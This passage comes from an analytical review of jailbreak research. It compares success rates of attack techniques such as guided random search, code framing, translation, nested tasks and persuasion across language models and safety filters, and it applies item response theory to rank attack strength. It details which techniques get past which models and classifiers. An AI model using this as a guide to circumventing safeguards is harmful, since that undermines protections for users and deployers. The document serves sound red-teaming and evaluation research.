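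The success rates themselves deserve little trust, because the judge, Phi-4, was also one of the targets and counted partial answers as successes. It rated only 7.1% of the obfuscation replies as fully harmful, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. This leniency may partly explain the contrast with Franco's results, where static obfuscation almost never worked. The targets also differ greatly, since these are small models without the protection of a commercial service.

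### The early grids

The first large comparisons already showed uneven results across targets. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Success rates were similar for large and small models of the same family but differed greatly between families. Testing a technique on ten models from two families may therefore provide little more evidence than testing it on one model from each.

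Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, published a smaller grid with 100 harmful goals:

| Technique | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written role-play text | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guided random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |
| Gradient search | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Automated rewriting | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |

The role-play text, which was the most popular one on a public website, ranks first on Vicuna but fails on every goal on the other three models. Chao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had patched its models against it. Guided random search, which makes random edits and keeps those that bring the target closer to complying, ranks first on those three models and is one goal short of first on Vicuna. A test on Vicuna alone would have shown almost no difference between the two techniques.

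One reversal in this grid comes from the test procedure. Gradient search beats automated rewriting on Vicuna and Llama 2 but loses to it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Gradient search needs access to a model's internal calculations, which OpenAI doesn't provide, so Chao and colleagues tested the GPT models with strings they had found on Vicuna. The gradient search row therefore contains direct attacks on Vicuna and Llama 2 and transferred attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

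### How well ten targets agree

Later grids are much larger, but most don't report how well the orders agree. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 techniques on 49 models, with the same attacker model throughout. Guided random search had the highest average success rate, 24%, ahead of a hand-written role-play text at 15% and a simple rewording at 13%. The paper describes a clear hierarchy, along with unexpectedly high success rates for particular pairs of technique and model. It shows the rates for each target in a heat map but gives no measure of agreement. The averages don't show whether a technique led on most of the 49 models or did extremely well on a few.

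Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, tested 37 attacks on 20 more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They found that techniques which adapt over several turns did best and that fixed templates were increasingly ineffective, which resembles the coarse order in Franco's study. They also describe vulnerability as "polarized". Against Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, one multi-turn technique succeeded on 1.5% of goals and another on 90.5%. That contrast alone is not evidence of technique-target interaction, because the first technique could be weak against every target. Only its results on other targets can rule that out.

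Xu and colleagues report results for every combination of 13 techniques and ten models released between 2023 and 2025, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 goals per combination and a margin of error of at most 7 points. That is precise enough to usefully calculate how similar the order of techniques is across models, although the techniques had unequal budgets.

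Kendall's W extends rank correlation to any number of targets. For each technique, add up its ranks on all m targets. If the targets agree, some techniques will have very low totals and others very high ones. If they don't, the totals will all be similar. With S as the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 when all the orders are identical and averages 1/m when they are unrelated. For this grid, m = 10, n = 13 and S = 7,054, which gives W = 0.39. Unrelated orders would average 0.1 and almost never reach 0.39. The average rank correlation across pairs of the ten targets is 0.32, so a technique's rank on one model only weakly predicts its rank on another.

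Averaging over several targets helps. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how much more reliable a longer test is, gives the expected correlation between the average ranks on k targets and on k others, where r is the average correlation between single targets:

r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.32 and k = 5, the result is about 0.7, so the technique rankings from two random halves of these ten models would agree fairly well. This gives some support to the population view, that a technique's strength is relative to a stated set of targets.

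The rankings agree less when the models are split by robustness. On six of the models, the 13 techniques succeeded more than 40% of the time on average. The other four (Qwen2.5-Max, o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) were more resistant. The average ranks on the two groups correlate at 0.38. Most of the disagreement comes from guided random search, which succeeded on 91% to 99% of goals on the six less resistant models and on 0% to 5% on the other four. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.77. A ranking based on the less resistant models would have put guided random search first, even though it hardly works on the others, but would have placed most of the other techniques roughly correctly.

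### Different summaries of the same grid

Anyone who wants a single ranking has to reduce each row of a grid to one number. The table shows five ways of doing this for the five techniques with the highest average success rates in the grid by Xu and colleagues. In a "nested task", the attacker rewords the request and places it inside an ordinary-looking task. "Template mutation" means automatically varying ready-made prompts.

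| Technique | Mean rate | Mean rank | Targets at 50% or more | Targets at 90% or more | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested task | 66.5% | 3.6 | 8 | 1 | 0% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 61.4% | 4.2 | 8 | 0 | 25% |
| Guided random search | 57.8% | 5.5 | 6 | 6 | 0% |
| Framing as computer code | 54.5% | 4.8 | 6 | 0 | 28% |
| Template mutation | 52.2% | 5.8 | 6 | 1 | 1% |

The nested task has the highest mean rate and the best mean rank. Guided random search breaks by far the most targets almost completely, and code framing has the best worst-case result. Code framing moves ahead of guided random search when the measure changes from mean rate to mean rank, because ranks don't reflect the size of a lead.

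These summaries measure different things. The mean rate is the chance of success against a model picked at random from the ten. The lowest rate matters more to an attacker who doesn't know which model is behind a service. The count of broken targets depends on the threshold. At 50%, guided random search breaks two fewer targets than the multi-turn conversation, but at 90% it breaks six more.

Xu and colleagues add a concentration index, borrowed from the way economists measure whether a few firms dominate a market. If α₁ to α_N are a technique's success rates on N targets, the index is:

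C = Σ (αᵢ / Σαⱼ)²

Each term is the square of one target's share of the technique's total success. The index is 1 if the technique works on only one target and 1/N if it works equally well on all N targets. Code framing scores 0.11, close to the minimum of 0.10 for ten targets, and guided random search scores 0.16. The index measures how evenly a technique succeeds across targets, not how often. Random resampling also scores 0.16, though its mean success rate is only 18%, and a technique that succeeded on 1% of goals on every target would score 0.10.

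The researchers also measured transfer by building prompts against four source models and trying them on three others. The transfer rate, η, is the success rate on the new target, and the transfer ratio, γ = η / α, divides it by the success rate on the source, α. Techniques rank very differently on the two measures. Guided random search had the highest average transfer rate, 43.4%, but a ratio of only 0.46. A technique that splits the request into harmless-looking pieces ranked tenth of 13 on transfer rate, with 11.4%, but first on the ratio, with 2.62.

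A ratio above 1 means the prompts worked better on the new target than on the model they were built for. Xu and colleagues attribute such ratios to the source models having better safeguards than the new targets. The splitting technique succeeded on only 2.5% of goals on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the four sources, so a transfer rate of 10% from that model would give a ratio of 4. The transfer ratio therefore depends on the technique and on the robustness of both models, and a weak technique can rank first.

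## Why a technique works on one target and fails on another

Two models can rank the same techniques differently because their safety training left different gaps. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt set out this explanation in *Jailbroken* (2023), when the leading targets were GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. They described two ways in which safety training fails:

- **Competing objectives:** developers train a model to follow instructions and be helpful as well as to refuse harmful requests. A prompt can set these aims against each other.
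- **Mismatched generalisation:** a model learns to read far more kinds of text than its safety training covers. It may understand a request in a cipher or a rare language without having learned to refuse it there.

Both would produce technique-target interaction, since developers balance the aims differently and train on different examples of what to refuse.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, provide a recent check on six targets with 100 harmful goals. Four of their techniques disguise the request. They translate it into nine languages, scramble its letters or words, present it as a programming job, or hide it in a series of other tasks. With 36 tries per goal, the success rates were:

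| Technique | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 94% | 9% | 26% | 63% | 8% | 6% |
| Translation | 100% | 71% | 88% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Scrambled text | 98% | 58% | 81% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Code framing | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 24% |
| Task series | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 60% |

On GPT-3.5, the four disguises have about the same success rate. On GPT-4o, translation never works, while the other three succeed on at least 80% of goals. Claude Sonnet 4 resists both translation and scrambled text, but the task series still works on most goals. These results fit mismatched generalisation, and developers seem to close the gaps one at a time, so a model that has learned to refuse in Thai or Swahili may still comply when the request is inside a programming exercise.

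Techniques that exploit competing objectives have worked less consistently across models. Luo and Han also tested kinds of instruction from the 2023 paper that try to control the form of the reply, with five tries per goal. Dictating how the reply should begin worked on 99% of goals on Vicuna and 87% on GPT-3.5, but did no better than the plain request on Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Forbidding the usual wording of a refusal still worked on 38% of goals on GPT-4o, compared with 7% for the plain request. Both instructions exploit the same conflict between helpfulness and refusal, so we can't predict how well a technique will work on a given model just from knowing why it works.

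A well-known technique can make a request less likely to succeed. Three popular role-play prompts that give the model a fixed persona succeeded on 95% to 100% of goals on Vicuna. On GPT-4o, none of them ever succeeded, although the plain request worked on 7% of goals. On Claude Sonnet 4, the three prompts succeeded only once in total, while the plain request worked on 5% of goals. Luo and Han suspect that developers have trained newer models against fixed personas. If so, the persona now helps the model recognize the request as a jailbreak attempt.

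### Tasks that weaker targets can't do

Some techniques fail because the target isn't capable enough. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 would answer certain encoded requests that GPT-3.5 could not read. For a disguised request to succeed, the target has to understand it and then comply:

P(success) = P(understands) × P(complies, given that it understands)

Suppose a weak model decodes a cipher 20% of the time and complies with 90% of what it decodes, so the attack succeeds 18% of the time. A stronger and better-trained model decodes 95% and complies with 40% of that, so the attack succeeds 38% of the time. In this invented example, the more cautious model looks less safe because it decodes the cipher more often. With a plain request, which both models can read, the weak one would be much easier to jailbreak.

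Luo and Han's results provide a rough test of this. Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5 each answered a plain harmful request on about 32% of single tries. After one pass through each disguise's variants, scrambled text had succeeded on 62% of goals on Vicuna and 92% on GPT-3.5, and the task series on 52% and 86%. GPT-3.5 is the more capable model, so it may have followed the disguises better. But the two models also had different safety training, and translation succeeded more often on Vicuna (99%) than on GPT-3.5 (62%). The differences almost disappear in the table above because, with 36 tries, even a model that often misreads a disguise will eventually read it correctly.

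Whether a small model's muddled reply counts as a successful attack depends on the judge. Under a strict rule such as JailMeter's, which requires a complete answer to the request, the reply counts as a failure and the model looks robust. Keyword matching would count the same reply as a success.

### The model that writes the attack

Automated rewriting, tree search and persuasion all need a language model to write the prompts, so their success rates depend on that model as well as the target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They used 22 open-weight models as attackers and 29 models as targets. The attackers had been trained further to stop them refusing the job. The researchers ran automated rewriting, tree search, persuasion and a multi-turn conversation on more than 600 attacker-target pairs.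 Each attack had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful goals, and a single success counted as achieving the goal. Every target had the same system prompt.

They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The capability gap is the attacker's score minus the target's, with both in log-odds:

gap = log-odds(attacker's score) − log-odds(target's score)

For each target they took the best of the four techniques with each attacker, and fitted a straight line relating the log-odds of success to the gap. The median line, leaving out the Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, was:

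log-odds(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When an attacker and a target both score 62%, the gap is zero and the line gives a success rate of about 31%. The same attacker would succeed on about 68% of goals against a target that scores 40%, and on about 9% against one that scores 80%.

By the same arithmetic, changing only the attacker from one that scores 40% to one that scores 62% raises the predicted success rate against a target that scores 62% from about 9% to 31%. Two papers could therefore report very different strengths for "automated rewriting" on the same target without either being wrong. Panfilov and colleagues think this happened with the multi-turn technique, which did worse than tree search in their tests. They attribute its original success to using GPT-4 as the attacker.

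A better attacker helps some techniques more than others, which can change their ranking. The lines for the four techniques have different slopes, so they cross somewhere, and the stronger techniques have steeper lines. Overall, rewriting and tree search beat persuasion and the multi-turn conversation on an equal query budget, with tree search doing best across the larger gaps. On the more robust targets, however, persuasion and the multi-turn conversation had the higher success rates.

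Luo and Han found a similar reversal using 80 queries per goal. Persuasion beat tree search by 94% to 33% on Llama 3.1 8B, but lost by 59% to 78% on GPT-3.5 and by 3% to 17% on Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 3 70B wrote the persuasive prompts, while the much weaker Vicuna 13B ran the tree search. The difference in attackers would explain a general advantage for persuasion, but not why the order changes, because the same two models attacked every target. Llama models may write prompts that work unusually well on other Llama models.

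#### Families that leave the curve

The gap predicts success better for some target families than for others. Qwen2.5, Mistral and Vicuna models follow similar curves, and the Qwen2.5 curve also came close to the results for the closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google. Attackers must be more capable to reach the same success rate against Llama 3 models. Llama 3 8B and the three sizes of Llama 2 don't fit at all, because they resisted attackers far more capable than themselves.

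Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 refuses too many requests, including some harmless ones, and that Llama 3 8B was probably trained against attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. A developer can therefore make a model much more robust than expected from its capability, at least against these four techniques.

That exception also affects how to read the rule. More capable models are usually newer and have usually had more safety training, so the curve may partly reflect that training. Nobody outside the companies knows how much each model received. The test score is a convenient stand-in for both the attacker's skill and the target's defences, but the paper acknowledges that it's imperfect.

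The median line leads to a forecast that human attackers will become less effective once models pass human-level capability. This forecast is less certain than the measurements because it represents a person by a single MMLU-Pro score of 89.8% and assumes that the four techniques resemble what people do. Unlike these techniques, people reuse a trick that worked on one goal when they move to the next. Attackers' success also correlates more closely with their scores in social sciences than in science and engineering, which suggests that a single overall score misses some of what makes a good attacker.

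### Filters around the model

Adding a filter can reverse the ranking of two techniques even when the model stays the same. Luo and Han reran five attacks on Vicuna 7B with different filters around it. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, blocks incoming prompts it classifies as malicious. A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose text is too improbable according to a language model. Llama Guard 3, another classifier, checks the prompt together with the reply.

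| Technique | No filter | Prompt Guard 2 | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided random search | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |
| Task series | 100% | 57% | 100% | 97% |
| Refusal-wording instruction | 94% | 0% | 94% | 4% |
| Gradient search | 93% | 60% | 1% | 13% |
| Nested task | 91% | 94% | 94% | 39% |

Without a filter, all five techniques succeed on more than 90% of goals. Prompt Guard 2 stops guided random search completely but lets gradient search through on 60% of goals. The perplexity filter lets guided random search through on 100% of goals and gradient search on only 1%. Gradient search produces strings of near-gibberish, which a perplexity filter catches. Guided random search also adds an odd string, but attaches it to a long passage of ordinary prose, which probably keeps the prompt's average improbability low.

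The nested task gets past both input filters. Llama Guard 3 cuts its success rate to 39%, presumably because the harm is easier to detect in the reply than in the prompt, but hardly affects the task series. So on this one model, the nested task is the strongest technique when the filter is Prompt Guard 2, and the task series is the strongest when the filter is Llama Guard 3.

Chu et al. (2025), who used the weak one-try baseline, found a similar pattern when they tested their 17 techniques against eight defences. One method fell from near-total success to 0% under a single filter, while two rewriting methods stayed above 15% under all eight defences. They conclude that what they call heuristic-based attacks can reach high success rates but are easy for defences to stop. A ranking based on unprotected models would overrate such attacks for anyone who runs a filter.

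Some defences work through the model, so the result depends on the technique, the defence and the model together. One of Luo and Han's defences adds a reminder to behave safely to the user's prompt. It cut the success rate of gradient search from 94% to 3% on GPT-3.5, but only from 93% to 59% on Vicuna. It barely affected the nested task on either model. So we can't work out a technique's strength against a whole system by measuring the model and the defence separately and subtracting one from the other.

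Luo and Han chose attacks that worked on undefended models and didn't revise them to get past each filter. An attacker who knew about the filter might do better than the zeros in the table.

### Weaknesses that models share

Attacks built on one model can work on another, which suggests that models share some weaknesses. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what makes attacks transfer. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 techniques to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT rubric.

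They define a prompt's strength on a model as the mean of its ten scores, and its success as the highest of the ten. A prompt that gets one fully harmful reply and nine refusals has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. This strength score describes one variant on one model, so it is narrower than a technique's strength across targets.

The other quantity is how similarly two models represent text. A language model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, and prompts it treats as alike have similar lists. Angell and colleagues fed 10,000 harmless prompts to each model and recorded the 100 other prompts closest to each one. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour links found in both, divided by the number found in either. If the models have 50 of the 100 neighbours in common for every prompt, the similarity is 50 / 150, or about 0.33. Using only harmless prompts keeps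 refusals from affecting the measure.

For each pair of models, the study then tested how well a prompt's strength on the first model predicts its success on the second, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Given one random prompt that succeeds on the second model and one that fails, the AUROC is the probability that the successful prompt was stronger on the first model. A value of 0.5 means that strength doesn't help predict success, and 1 means that it predicts success perfectly.

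A jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another better when the two models were more similar. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The study doesn't separate how much transfer is due to strength from how much is due to similarity, because it uses strength to predict success within each pair and similarity to help explain why those predictions are better for some pairs than for others.

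This result suggests that models form groups within which attacks have similar strengths, which fits neither extreme answer about ranking. If strength depended on the prompt alone, a prompt's strength on one model should predict its success about equally well on any other, and if every pairing of prompt and model were independent, it should predict nothing.

However, similar models often come from the same family and may also share safety training. To separate the effect of similarity from that of shared safety training, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, in three pairings across families. In one pairing, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then transferred better to the model it had imitated. This is stronger evidence that similarity causes transfer than the correlation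 is, because the imitating model wasn't trained on the other model's answers to harmful requests. But imitation may change more than the measured similarity, and the gains in transfer didn't closely follow the gains in similarity.

The version published in 2026, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, attributes transfer to how models represent text rather than to an accident of safety training. This differs less from the 2023 explanation than it seems to, because two models that represent text alike may well fail to extend their refusals to the same kinds of input. Shared representations could therefore explain why the models have the same gaps.

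Other work points to both shared weaknesses and limits on transfer. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, extracted a direction in a model's internal activity from one class of jailbreaks and used it to weaken quite different classes. Techniques that look unrelated may therefore exploit the same mechanism. *One Leak Away* (2025) shows that common ancestry also matters. It used the internal activity of Llama 2 7B Chat to predict whether a jailbreak would transfer to models adapted from that one, with an accuracy of around 75% or higher. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), however, reports that attacks that directly manipulated a model's internal representations, instead of its input text, broke the model they were made for but failed on others.

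The effect of a prompt's origin can therefore be mistaken for a property of the technique. In Luo and Han's tests without filters, gradient search succeeded on 97% of goals on Llama 2 and 30% on Llama 3.1, but three of its five strings came from a search on Llama 2 itself. Guided random search succeeded on 2% of goals on Llama 2 and 100% on Llama 3.1, but Luo and Han reused a published text for it instead of running a new search on each target. In the grid by Chao and colleagues, guided random search had succeeded on 90% of goals on Llama 2.

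### What similar defences would change

Of the reasons that rankings differ between targets, differences in filters are the one that shared defences would reduce most directly. An input filter will block or pass a fixed prompt regardless of which model it protects. When Luo and Han put Prompt Guard 2 and a second input classifier around both Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the five techniques ranked in the same order on both. The nested task succeeded on 43% of goals on Vicuna and 57% on GPT-3.5, the task series on 9% and 10%, gradient search on 3% on each, and the other two on none. The two models were already similarly easy to jailbreak, so this is a weak test. It also shows the drawback of sharing a filter, since an attack that gets past it on one product will probably get past it on the others.

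More similar safety training would have a narrower effect. If developers trained against the same published attacks, those attacks would fall to the bottom of the ranking on every target, as the fixed personas already have on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Rankings would become more similar across targets, but mainly for techniques that no longer work. The order of the remaining techniques would still depend on which gaps each developer had missed.

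Targets would still differ in capability, because a filter doesn't make a small model able to read a cipher. Using one attacking model throughout removes differences between attackers, but that model will still have a larger advantage over some targets than others. In Franco's tests, persuasion's success varied widely even among models from the same developer, Anthropic.

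## Item response theory: attacks and models on one scale

A high jailbreak success rate may mean a strong attack or a weak target. Exam marks are ambiguous in the same way when pupils sit different papers, because a high mark may mean an able pupil or an easy paper. Psychologists separate the two explanations with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estim
ates the difficulty of test items and the ability of test takers together, on one scale.

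The Danish statistician Georg Rasch developed the simplest version after a request from the Ministry of Social Affairs in 1951. As he recalls in *On Specific Objectivity* (1977), the ministry wanted to trace the progress of 125 former pupils who had struggled to read. Their tests had become harder over the years, so their error counts weren't comparable. Rasch gave each of about 500 schoolchildren two or three of the test texts and used the results to estimate how hard the texts were relative to one another.

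Stanford University's *Application*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI systems, applies item response theory to jailbreaks. It treats target models as test takers and attacks as test items. Resisting an attack counts as a correct answer, so a strong attack is a difficult item. In practice, each item is a single attack variant built around one harmful request.

### The Rasch model

The Rasch model gives each target a robustness θ and each attack a strength b. The chance that the target resists depends only on the difference:

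P(resist) = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If θ equals b, the target resists half the time. If θ is 2 higher than b, it resists 88% of the time, and if θ is 2 lower, 12%. The log-odds that the attack succeeds are simply:

log-odds(success) = b − θ

This model fits the earlier invented table in which persuasion, role-play and encoding rank in the same order on targets X, Y and Z. The techniques have strengths of 1.4, 0 and −1.4, and the targets have robustness values of −1.4, 0 and 1.4, respectively.

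### How the target cancels out

On a single target, the log-odds gap between two attacks with strengths b₁ and b₂ is:

(b₁ − θ) − (b₂ − θ) = b₁ − b₂

The target's robustness cancels out, so under the Rasch model the gap between two attacks is the same on every target, and so is their order. This equation expresses the technique view, but for single attacks rather than whole techniques.

The cancellation also makes it possible to compare two attacks without knowing how robust the targets are. Suppose a researcher tries both attacks once on each of many targets. The targets that resist both, or fall to both, don't help to show which attack is stronger. Among the rest:

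P(the first succeeds, given that exactly one does) = e^(b₁) / (e^(b₁) + e^(b₂))

If only the first attack succeeds on 75 targets and only the second succeeds on 25, the odds are 3 to 1 and the estimated difficulty gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. Apart from chance, the estimate would be the same whether the targets were fragile or robust. Rasch had found a similar result for reading speed, but he recognized its importance only after the economist Ragnar Frisch repeatedly expressed amazement at it.

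Rasch called such comparisons "specifically objective". They are objective because the result doesn't depend on which test takers or other items the researcher used. "Specifically" means that this holds only within a stated frame of reference, meaning a particular collection of items, test takers and possible outcomes. So even a perfect fit on 50 targets would show only that attack strength doesn't depend on which targets are chosen from among those like the 50. A model trained in a new way might fall outside that frame of reference.

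Rasch contrasts this with a "local" comparison, using the example of two ashtrays dropped from six heights. Both survive the two lowest falls and break at the two highest, but only the heavy one survives the middle two. Someone who tested only the extremes would conclude that they were equally solid. Comparing two jailbreaks on a single chatbot is local in the same way, so two attacks that both fail on it may still differ greatly in strength.

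Researchers have to choose the scale's zero point, for instance by setting the average robustness of their targets to 0, because adding the same number to every θ and every b leaves the predictions unchanged. The unit is also a choice. One step in log-odds is convenient, but doubling every number and halving the difference inside σ would describe the same data. Stanford University's *Models*, an earlier chapter of the textbook, compares such a scale to degrees Celsius. The difference in strength between two attacks is meaningful, but an attack with a strength of 2 is not twice as strong as one with a strength of 1.

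### Three Claude models as a test

The prediction of a constant gap is easy to check on the counts in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco's study of three Anthropic models with 7,826 requests each:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, successes | 667 | 393 | 685 |
| One-shot persuasion, successes | 235 | 33 | 597 |
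| Gap in log-odds | 1.10 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The standard error comes from the number of successes (s) and failures (f) of each technique:

SE = √(1/s₁ + 1/f₁ + 1/s₂ + 1/f₂)

The gaps on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 differ by 1.42, about seven times the standard error of that difference. The gaps on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 differ by 0.95, nearly ten times the standard error. Sampling error can't explain differences this large. If we treat tree search and persuasion as single items, the Rasch model doesn't fit, even though their order is the same on all three targets.

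Franco's switch to a newer attacker model could confound only the comparisons with Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker, and their gaps differ by far more than chance would explain.

A more general objection is that each success rate is an average over thousands of requests, so the Rasch model could hold for every request and still produce uneven gaps between the averages. Suppose that only 722 of the 7,826 requests (9%) could ever succeed, and that these were the same requests on both models and equally easy to break. Tree search would then have succeeded on 92% of them against Opus 4.8 and 54% against Fable 5, and persuasion on 33% and 5%. The log-odds gap between the two techniques would be 3.2 on both models, and the Rasch model would fit these two columns perfectly.

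Franco's results by category count against this defense. Under the Rasch model, attack difficulty also cancels when two targets are compared, so every attack should put the targets in the same order. On cybersecurity requests, tree search had 83 successes against Opus 4.8 and 8 against Fable 5.1. On social harms such as hate speech, it had 79 against Opus 4.8 and 137 against Fable 5.1. The newer attacker model might explain the increase on social harms, but a generally stronger attacker can't explain the drop on cybersecurity, so one robustness number per target isn't enough to describe these data.

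A cleaner test would use success rates for individual requests. Psychologists can't measure these in people, who remember questions they have already seen, but an AI system that keeps no memory between conversations can face the same attack hundreds of times. According to the Stanford University textbook, this makes the assumptions behind the scale testable. Its proposed test keeps the difference θ − b but replaces the logistic curve with any rising curve that fits the data. If such a curve exists, strength and robustness are additive, and only the log-odds scale was wrong. Otherwise, attacks and models interact in a way that changing the scale can't remove.

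The textbook also warns against the opposite error of deleting items until the test comes out well, which a researcher can nearly always do, even with pure noise. A jailbreak benchmark could likewise produce a consistent ranking of its remaining attacks by dropping every attack whose results didn't fit.

### When the curves cross

The Rasch model assumes that all attacks respond equally sharply to robustness. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each attack a discrimination, a:

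P(resist) = σ(a(θ − b))

A small gain in robustness makes a large difference to whether an attack with a high a succeeds. An attack with a low a works moderately well on both fragile and robust targets. The strength b is still the robustness at which a target resists half the time. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses this model rather than Rasch because items in safety benchmarks vary substantially in discrimination.

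Take attack A with a = 2 and b = 0, and attack B with a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. Their success rates are:

| Robustness of the target | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| θ = −1 | 88% | 56% |
| θ = 0 | 50% | 44% |
| θ = 0.17 | 42% | 42% |
| θ = 1 | 12% | 32% |

A is the stronger attack against fragile targets and B against robust ones. The curves cross where 2θ = 0.5(θ + 0.5), which gives θ ≈ 0.17. In general, two attacks with different discriminations cross at:

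θ = (a₁b₁ − a₂b₂) / (a₁ − a₂)

The targets in this example differ in only one way. No target has a special weakness to B, and nobody has trained one against A. So a reversal in the order of two attacks between two targets does not by itself show that robustness comes in several kinds. The reversal also means that sorting attacks by b can mislead. A has the higher b, but a developer with a robust model should worry more about B.

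In the two-parameter model, the log-odds gap between two targets on any one attack is a(θ₁ − θ₂). Since a is positive, the more robust target does better against every attack, though by varying amounts. The model therefore still ranks targets independently of the attacks, but the order of the attacks depends on the target. If the crossing point for attacks A and B lies outside the range of real targets, their order is stable in practice. If it lies inside, their overall order depends on how many targets fall on each side of it, as in the population view.

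Unequal discrimination may not fully explain Franco's figures. Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the log-odds of success fell by 0.57 for tree search and 1.99 for persuasion, so persuasion's discrimination would have to be about 3.5 times as high. Two targets can always be fitted this way, but the third, Fable 5.1, provides a check. Tree search did almost equally well on Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8, so the two models should have almost the same θ, and persuasion should succeed on about 3.3% of requests on Fable 5.1. Sampling error could raise that to about 5%, but the actual rate was 7.6%. Either the new attacker model made persuasion much stronger, or Fable 5.1 has a weakness to persuasion that a single θ doesn't capture. The check is inconclusive, however, because averaging over requests affects it too.

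Psychologists disagree about what to do when items differ in discrimination. The Rasch school would discard the items that don't fit its model, since only the Rasch model gives a unit that means the same on every item. Others keep them and use the more flexible two-parameter model, because discarding them loses information about which items separate test takers best. The choice of model also changes what a score means. Under the Rasch model, the number of attacks a target resists contains all the information in the data about its θ. *Position* (2025) notes that under the two-parameter model, two systems with the same number of right answers can get different ability estimates if their mistakes fall on items with different discriminations.

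### Estimating strengths from an incomplete grid

Nobody has run every published attack on every model, and IRT doesn't require it. The usual method looks for the values of θ, b and a that make the observed results most probable. Writing y = 1 for an attack resisted and y = 0 for a success, it maximises:

Σ [ y · ln P + (1 − y) · ln(1 − P) ]

Here P is the model's probability that the target resists, and the sum covers only the tested pairs. The fitting algorithm starts with guesses for b and θ and then corrects them. It raises an attack's b if the attack succeeds more often than the current values predict, and raises a target's θ if the target resists more often than predicted.

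Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated how well plain averages rank products when some results are missing. In one simulation, eight security products faced six types of attack, but a third of the pairs were missing and one weak product faced only easy attacks. The ranking by average score had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true one and put the third-best product first. The two-parameter model recovered the true order exactly, though the test favoured it because Kang generated the data from that same model. An average success rate would similarly exaggerate the strength of an attack that researchers had tried only on weak targets.

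A school exam has thousands of pupils and perhaps 50 questions, whereas a jailbreak study may have thousands of attacks and only ten targets, so each b is estimated from very few test takers. With one try on each of ten targets, the standard error of b is at best 1 / √(10 × 0.25), or about 0.63. The 95% margin of error would be more than 1.2 either way, which is larger than many of the differences a ranking is meant to detect. Twenty tries per target would cut the standard error to about 0.14, but the estimate would still apply only to those ten targets.

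An attack that never succeeds has no finite estimate, because lowering its b always improves the fit to the data. *Learning*, the chapter on estimation in Stanford University's textbook, recommends adding a prior, a mild assumption that most values lie within a few units of zero, which pulls extreme estimates back toward that range. Many attacks never succeed against frontier models, so the lowest strength estimates for attacks on these models may reflect the prior more than the data.

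Estimating every θ along with every b also causes a bias, because errors in each set of estimates affect the other. In exams, this bias shrinks only as the number of items grows, no matter how many people take the test. The chapter describes two remedies. One conditions on each test taker's total score, which removes θ from the equations but works only for the Rasch model. The other assumes that the θ values follow a bell-shaped distribution and averages over it, which also works for the two-parameter model.

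### Linking two laboratories' results

Results from separate studies can share a scale if the studies have some attacks in common. Suppose one laboratory tests attacks P and Q on its targets and finds that P is 0.8 stronger. Another tests Q and R on different targets and finds that Q is 0.5 stronger. If the Rasch model holds for all these attacks and targets, P is 1.3 stronger than R, even though neither laboratory tested both P and R.

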